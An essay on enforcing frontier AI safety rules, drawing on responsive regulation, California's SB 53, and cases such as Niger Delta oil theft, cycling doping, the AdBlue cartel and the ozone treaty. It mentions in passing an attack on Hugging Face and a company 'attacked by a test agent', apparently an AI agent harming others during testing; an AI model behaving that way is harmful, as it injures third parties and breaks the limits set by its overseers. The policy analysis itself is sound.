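In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite advise regulators to start with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if a company doesn't respond. They draw the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, then warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. Most cases should end near the base. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

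Persuasion works better when the company knows that harsher penalties could follow. Suppose a regulator sends a letter to a developer that has published an inadequate risk report, and a proper report would cost $2 million. If the worst possible penalty is a $1 million fine, ignoring the letter is cheaper. But if the developer sees even a 2% chance that the regulator will eventually suspend a model, at a cost of $300 million, ignoring the letter costs it $6 million on average, so it will write the report. A demand to delay a release is harder to enforce if the delay would cost $100 million, because the chance of suspension would have to be above a third.

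Ayres and Braithwaite argue against starting with the harshest penalty. Persuasion is cheap, so the regulator can save its money and lawyers for companies that resist. Managers who meant to comply may resent being punished and stop volunteering information. But some companies will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades.

Starting at the bottom also helps the regulator tell reluctant violators from free-riders. A small deployer that lacks the developer's test results can say so when the first letter arrives, and the regulator can go after the developer instead. A free-rider will run out of excuses as the regulator removes each obstacle.

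SB 53 provides the base of an enforcement pyramid and only one mild sanction above it, a $1 million fine. To seek a stronger remedy, Bonta had to turn to unfair competition and nuisance law, under which a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The EU's powers include the harsher sanctions higher up the pyramid, but the Commission has not yet shown that it will use them.

Like Ostrom's graduated sanctions, the pyramid works better for late reports than for releases that could cause a catastrophe. A regulator could require its approval before such a release, which in effect means starting near the top of the pyramid.

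### Giving outsiders the means to push

A regulator that spends years persuading the same few companies may start to adopt their views. AI expertise is scarce, so regulators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. Among those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has moved to OpenAI.

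Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy, which they call *tripartism*, brings in a public interest group as a third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and has the same right to sue as the regulator. A company that wants lenient treatment then has to win over both the group and the regulator. If the group becomes too friendly with the company, a rival group can compete to replace it.

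SB 53 gives outsiders some information but almost no power to enforce the rules. The Midas Project could compare GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's framework because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report, but the group could only complain. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which may review the report but doesn't have to. Developers' own incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish only an anonymized yearly summary.

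Outsiders have had to find other ways to get information and a hearing. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 groups urged Bonta to reopen the deal that let OpenAI restructure, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, according to EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026). In November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued five leading AI companies under the same unfair competition law Bonta is using (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property. California's supreme court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending money to counter the practice it objects to, so the non-profits may get a hearing.

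California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, already gives outsiders a clear right to sue. It requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Anyone can sue a violator after giving the state 60 days' notice, unless the state takes over the case, and a successful plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty. The reward attracts plenty of enforcers, but it also leads to lawsuits aimed mainly at quick settlements and to warnings on so many products that shoppers ignore them. An AI law could reduce these problems by limiting private lawsuits to clear duties, such as publishing a report, and letting a judge dismiss weak cases early.

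Responsive regulation fits Khan and Roy's argument better if the outsiders include parties with money at stake, because a small non-profit is weak next to a frontier developer. The law could give a company attacked by a test agent the right to see the developer's incident report, and give customers the right to cancel their contracts after an official finding. American law already lets companies sue competitors for false advertising, so a rival could challenge a false safety claim. These parties would provide evidence and keep pursuing the case, while the state would have the power to demand documents and impose the final penalty.

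Braithwaite made a related suggestion in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (2006). A government too weak to climb the pyramid alone can recruit another partner at each step, such as an industry body, a campaign group or a foreign regulator. A state that has few AI experts and can fine companies only $1 million is in a similar position.

### Should the state do it all?

A company's peers may never help much in enforcing rules against catastrophe. Supporters of direct regulation can argue that a government should therefore hire inspectors instead of looking for allies among them.

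There is good evidence that inspections can work. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied workplaces that California's safety agency had chosen at random. Compared with similar eligible workplaces that the agency didn't choose, injuries fell 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The honest audits in Gujarat also reduced pollution without help from rivals or neighbours.

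Inspecting frontier developers would be affordable. Placing 20 inspectors at each of ten developers would cost $100 million a year, at $500,000 per inspector. In the earlier example, releasing the model ten days early brings in the same amount in profit. It might be harder to find 200 people who could do the work and would choose it over a job at a developer. The inspectors would also need the power to hold back a release, which SB 53 doesn't give anyone.

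Direct regulation still depends on a government that wants to use it. The federal government buys AI for its armed forces and wants American companies to stay ahead of China. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and it stops the state's cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

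State governments have conflicts of interest too. California taxes the AI companies based there, and eight of its members of Congress intervened over SB 1047. Yet Bonta sued one of the state's most valuable companies less than four months after the company admitted the attack. Economic interest doesn't always stop a government from acting, at least after a victim has made the harm public.

Officials face much less pressure to act when a skipped test has harmed nobody. Legislators could make it harder for an agency to ignore such a violation by requiring it to answer any well-documented complaint, with reasons, within, say, 60 days. If the agency refused to act, the person who complained could ask a court to review the decision. The judge would only have to decide whether the agency had a lawful reason for leaving the violation alone, not run the safety programme.

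## Cases where compliance had no supporters

An agency's duty to answer complaints is useful only if somebody complains. In parts of Nigeria's Niger Delta, hardly anyone complains about oil theft, because nearly everyone earns something from it. Khan and Roy use the Delta to illustrate networked corruption.

### Who profits from stolen oil

Thieves tap the pipelines and sell some of the crude oil to ships. The rest goes to camps in the creeks, where workers heat it over open fires to make petrol, diesel and kerosene. The camps pollute the air and water, and some explode. *Mitigation and transformation solutions to networked corruption in artisanal refining* (Roy, Sewell and Dumnamene, 2022) reports on 51 interviews from late 2019 in two areas, Nembe and Bolo. The table gives the paper's figures for Nembe, converted at about 360 naira to the dollar.

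| Business in Nembe | Monthly profit |
|---|---|
| Stealing crude oil and selling it | $179,000 |
| Refining stolen oil | $82,000 |
| Selling the fuel to local people | $1,600 |
| Cooking for camp workers | $1,000 to $1,300 |
| Running a hotel | $270 to $360 |
| Fishing and farming (one household) | $220 |

These are rough estimates from people describing illegal work, and several partners may share each of the larger profits. But a woman who cooks for the camps makes about five times as much as a household that fishes and farms. The researchers estimate that 97% of the community in Bolo takes part in the trade in some way.

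People outside the creeks profit too. Politicians use the money to fight elections. *Artisanal Crude Oil Refining* (Dim, 2024) describes fuel importers and officials who gain when Nigeria's official refineries stand idle. The state refinery at Port Harcourt produced nothing in 2019. The national grid supplied power for a few hours a day at most, so people bought illegal diesel for their generators. Fuel from official filling stations contained even more sulphur in the researchers' tests, so buyers weren't giving up a cleaner product.

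People in Nembe and Bolo knew that the refining was illegal and bad for their health. But when the researchers asked a public meeting in Nembe about banning it, they got "a chorus of nos". People in Bolo would accept a ban only if the government guaranteed them the same income.

### Why soldiers joined in

Nigeria has kept a joint force of soldiers, sailors and police in the Delta since the early 2000s, partly to stop oil theft. Transparency International's *Military Involvement in Oil Theft in the Niger Delta* (2019), which draws on interviews and seven focus groups, describes members of the force taxing the trade instead. Thieves paid about $1,700 a night for each site where they loaded oil. Traders could pay for the checkpoints in advance by declaring how much fuel they were carrying, and soldiers then checked their loads against the declarations. When one camp missed a deadline to pay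 $11,000, soldiers reportedly both charged it a late fee and opened fire, killing someone.

Replacing the officers didn't help, because departing commanders reportedly left the thieves' phone numbers on file for their successors. The interviewees were anonymous, Transparency International calls its findings preliminary, and the navy has denied taking bribes.

The soldiers were cheap to bribe. One theft operation in Nembe paid the security forces about 3% of its sales. Khan told 80,000 Hours that people in the refining trade often earn more than they would in a very well-paid army job.

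### Why crackdowns hurt the poorest

The force has also destroyed hundreds of camps. Some residents thought the raids were meant to frighten operators into paying. Soldiers often burn the camps, which spreads the pollution. When a camp closes, the women who cook there lose their customers and have few savings, while men who made money from refining can move away or start again. The politicians and big exporters usually escape punishment.

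The raids didn't shrink the industry either. The Stakeholder Democracy Network, a campaign group that works in the Delta, found that refining was better organised and more profitable in 2016–17 than five years earlier.

Roy and colleagues therefore propose to reduce the harm first, with solar power to replace illegal diesel and clinics to treat illness caused by pollution. In the longer term, they want to create legal jobs that pay as well as the oil trade. They expect that people who no longer live off stolen oil may eventually object to neighbours who do. They accept that powerful offenders will go unpunished in the meantime, since Nigeria rarely punishes them anyway.

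There is little evidence that this works. The Stakeholder Democracy Network trained some people from the oil trade in welding, rice growing and fisheries. None went back to refining, and most reported a better life. But the network was reporting on its own programme, and one of Roy's co-authors works there. The people who joined may already have wanted to leave the trade. Nobody seems to have tried the full combination of clinics, solar power and jobs on a large scale.

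### Paying a former militant to guard the pipelines

In August 2022, Nigeria gave a contract to guard oil pipelines to Government Ekpemupolo, known as Tompolo, who had led a militant group that attacked pipelines. *Oil pipeline surveillance* (Okonkwo, 2022) reports that the contract was worth 48 billion naira a year, or roughly $110 million at the official exchange rate. It was one of five such contracts, according to MyJoyOnline.

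Officially reported oil losses then fell from 102,000 barrels a day in 2021 to 11,300 in 2024 and 9,600 in July 2025, according to S&P Global's *Nigeria oil theft at 16-year low, but challenges remain* (2025). This fits poorly with Khan's earlier advice against trying enforcement from above in the Delta at all.

The official figures are doubtful. Nigeria's regulator found that faulty metering explained 40% of the losses blamed on theft in 2020–22, according to Argus' *Nigeria cuts oil theft, upbeat on output growth plan*. But even if we take 40% off the 2021 figure, losses still fell by more than 80% by 2024. The guards may not have caused the whole drop, because the government also sent in the military and tried to improve relations with local communities.

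Oil theft hasn't stopped. *Navy recovers 85,000 litres of stolen crude products in Niger Delta* (Oduah, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the navy dismantled an illegal refining network that had restarted. *Nigeria’s Pipeline Security Costs Remain Unclear as Oil Theft Persists* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the state oil company's accounts don't show how much it spends on guards.

A guard like Tompolo has the power to stop thieves and, while his contract lasts, a reason to do so. The government may find it hard to stop paying him. Attacks on pipelines resumed in 2016, not long after the government issued a warrant for his arrest on corruption charges. Adibe's *Rentierism and Security Privatisation in the Nigerian Petroleum Industry* found that earlier contracts led excluded groups to attack more. Some earlier guards also ran illegal refineries. According to RANE's *Nigeria Government Faces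 Conflicting Pressure Surrounding Pipeline Protection Program* (2026), Tompolo's contract was due to expire in 2026, and in March activists marched in the capital to demand that the government share the work more widely.

### How professional cyclists enforced silence

Networks of people who benefit from breaking a rule can form in wealthy industries too. Professional cycling in the 1990s and 2000s had rich sponsors, doctors and a governing body, the UCI. Many leading riders used EPO, a drug that improves endurance by raising the number of red blood cells. Their teams won more, and the UCI had a more popular sport to promote. Riders who didn't dope lost out, and they had little power.

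Horizontal checks, in which competitors police each other, can also protect violations. In professional cycling, riders punished those who spoke out about doping. During the 1999 Tour de France, Christophe Bassons wrote about doping in a newspaper. Lance Armstrong, who was winning the race, told him to leave the sport, other riders shunned him, and he dropped out. During the 2004 Tour, Filippo Simeoni, who had testified against Armstrong's doctor, joined a small breakaway group. Armstrong chased him, although Simeoni was no threat to his lead. The others in the group knew that Armstrong's team would chase them if Simeoni stayed, so they wanted him gone, and he dropped back.

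The UCI, cycling's governing body, did little to help. The Cycling Independent Reform Commission, which the UCI set up, reported in 2015 that the UCI had put the sport's image first and given Armstrong special treatment. In 1999, for example, the UCI accepted a backdated prescription after he tested positive for a steroid. He later gave the UCI money, though the commission found no proof that it was in exchange for a cover-up.

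People who had no stake in the sport's profits, or had lost theirs, exposed the doping. In 1998 French customs officers found a large supply of drugs in a team's car. In 2010 Floyd Landis, who had lost his own Tour title for doping, publicly accused his former teammate Armstrong of doing the same. Federal investigators then questioned riders, who risked prison if they lied.

The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), which earns nothing from bicycle races, published its decision against Armstrong in October 2012. It had evidence from 26 people, including 11 of his former teammates. Several riders who confessed and testified got six-month bans, while Armstrong got a life ban and lost his seven Tour titles. He had declined to contest the case in arbitration, but he admitted doping in January 2013.

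Landis also sued under the False Claims Act, because the US Postal Service had sponsored the team. Armstrong settled for $5 million in 2018, and Landis received $1.1 million of it.

Nobody knows how much doping these cases stopped. One person told the 2015 commission that 20% of professional riders were still doping, and another put it at 90%.

### The carmakers who agreed not to do better

A diesel car can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from its exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. More fluid cleans the exhaust better, but it needs a bigger tank, which takes up space, or more frequent refills, which annoy drivers. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded on this technology from 2009 to 2014. They had agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills, and so assured each other that none would clean its exhaust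 much better than the law required.

None of the three carmakers had a reason to object. Each saved money, drivers avoided extra refills, and the harm fell on people breathing city air. The carmakers broke competition law by agreeing not to compete on cutting emissions beyond the legal minimum. The Commission did not accuse them of using this agreement to cheat on emissions tests, which was a separate scandal at Volkswagen.

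Daimler avoided its entire fine of about €727 million by reporting the cartel. Volkswagen and BMW had to pay €875 million between them.

AI developers writing a joint safety standard could make a similar agreement by promising not to run more tests than the standard requires. In its decision, the Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' technical cooperation, such as a common design for the AdBlue filler pipe. So developers should be able to share a test, as long as each remains free to run more tests than the others.

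### How producers came to support the ozone treaty

Producers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, at first opposed regulation but later supported it. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence. It also looked for substitutes but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed less likely. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal.

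Suppose research on a CFC substitute costs $100 million, and the substitute will earn $500 million if governments restrict CFCs and nothing if they don't. The research is worth doing only if the chance of restrictions is above 20%. A government can therefore change what a company wants years before any rule takes effect, by making restrictions look more likely.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. American environmentalists had sued to force their government to act, so American producers risked facing rules that wouldn't bind their European rivals. In 1986 DuPont supported international limits and resumed work on substitutes. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed on a complete phase-out.

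Historians disagree about whether the prospect of profit or the rule came first. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont supported limits because it expected to make more from substitutes than from CFCs, which had become a cheap commodity. Edward Parson (2003), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, says the treaty came first and credits much of the later progress to the industry experts who assessed alternatives for it. Richard Benedick also thinks the treaty set off the search for substitutes, though he may be biased because he led the American negotiators.

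DuPont had no substitute ready for most uses when it changed sides, which supports Parson and Benedick on one point. But it could have expected to profit from one later. Most likely, the threat of regulation gave producers a reason to want a treaty, and the treaty then made substitutes worth developing. As substitutes improved, governments could tighten the treaty with less resistance.

Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Researchers could detect the cheating by sampling air in another country, but they can't detect a skipped AI safety test that way.

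### What to try when nobody wants an AI rule

If nobody in the AI industry gains from a safety rule, a government can start by limiting the harm done when developers break it, which doesn't require their agreement. For example, if developers won't test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check what their customers are buying.

In 1997, before there was a test for EPO, cycling's governing body, the UCI, barred riders from racing if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood. This reduced the danger to their health, but riders then doped up to the limit. Similarly, if a regulator allowed untested models to have up to 10,000 users, developers might take this as permission not to test.

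The next option is to make compliance profitable. Liability and compulsory insurance can help, but purchasing rules can work faster. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that testing a model properly delays its release and costs the developer $300 million. If public agencies and hospitals buy only tested models, and their business is worth $400 million in profit, the developer makes $100 million more by testing than it loses. It also has a reason to expose a rival that fakes its results, because the rival is taking some of those customers.

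Governments could also announce a strict testing requirement several years ahead, so that companies invest in better and cheaper tests. But a company that profits from a rule may defend a bad version of it. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments didn't agree to cut them worldwide until 2016.

If compliance is still less profitable than breaking the rules, the government needs enforcers who don't share the profits, like the French customs officers or USADA. For AI, they might come from a country that has no frontier developer, or from an agency that neither buys AI nor promotes it. The Nigerian soldiers were outsiders too, but they soon had a share of the profits. A developer that gains $300 million by releasing a model early could offer an inspector 1% of that, or $3 million, which is six times what an inspector cost per year in the earlier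 calculation. It could also offer a job instead of a bribe. Inspectors should therefore not be allowed to own shares in developers or to work for them for some years after leaving the role, and a second agency should recheck some of their work.

The last resort is to withdraw the rule. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a law that almost everyone breaks can weaken other laws. The *Report on Oil Theft Mitigation Mechanisms for Nigeria* proposes legalising small-scale refining, as Nigeria has done with small-scale gold mining. Legal refiners would have less reason to hide from safety inspectors, but the theft of crude oil would continue unless they also had a legal supply.

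A law against removing the safeguards from a downloaded AI model might be worth dropping, because people can remove them at home where nobody sees. Regulators could concentrate instead on which models developers may publish. They should try the other options first, though, because the companies that profit from breaking a rule will be the quickest to call it unenforceable.

### When the harm can't be undone

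The strongest objection to this approach is that slow change does not protect against irreversible harm. It took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty, and scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until around 2066. That delay was tolerable because the damage was gradual and reversible. If AI carried a 5% risk of permanent catastrophe each year, spending ten years changing the industry's incentives would mean accepting a total risk of about 40%. Even at 1% a year, the total would be nearly 10%.

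Khan and Roy could reply that a crackdown that fails doesn't prevent the harm either. That argument is good in the Delta, where refiners can rebuild a camp in the next creek and a raid ruins the woman who cooks there, but it is much weaker for AI. There are only a few frontier developers, they depend on enormous data centres, and delaying a model mostly costs investors and well-paid staff money. Strict enforcement would therefore be easier than in the Delta and do much less harm to the poor.

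A rule against irreversible harm needs an enforcer outside the industry with the power to stop a release from the start, while slower measures continue. A government that shares in the profits may not want to create one. Pressure to act grew in cycling after a drugs seizure and in the ozone case after the discovery of the ozone hole, but with AI, waiting for the first disaster might be too late. A near miss like the attack on Hugging Face may be the best opportunity legislators get, so it would help to have a bill drafted before the next one.
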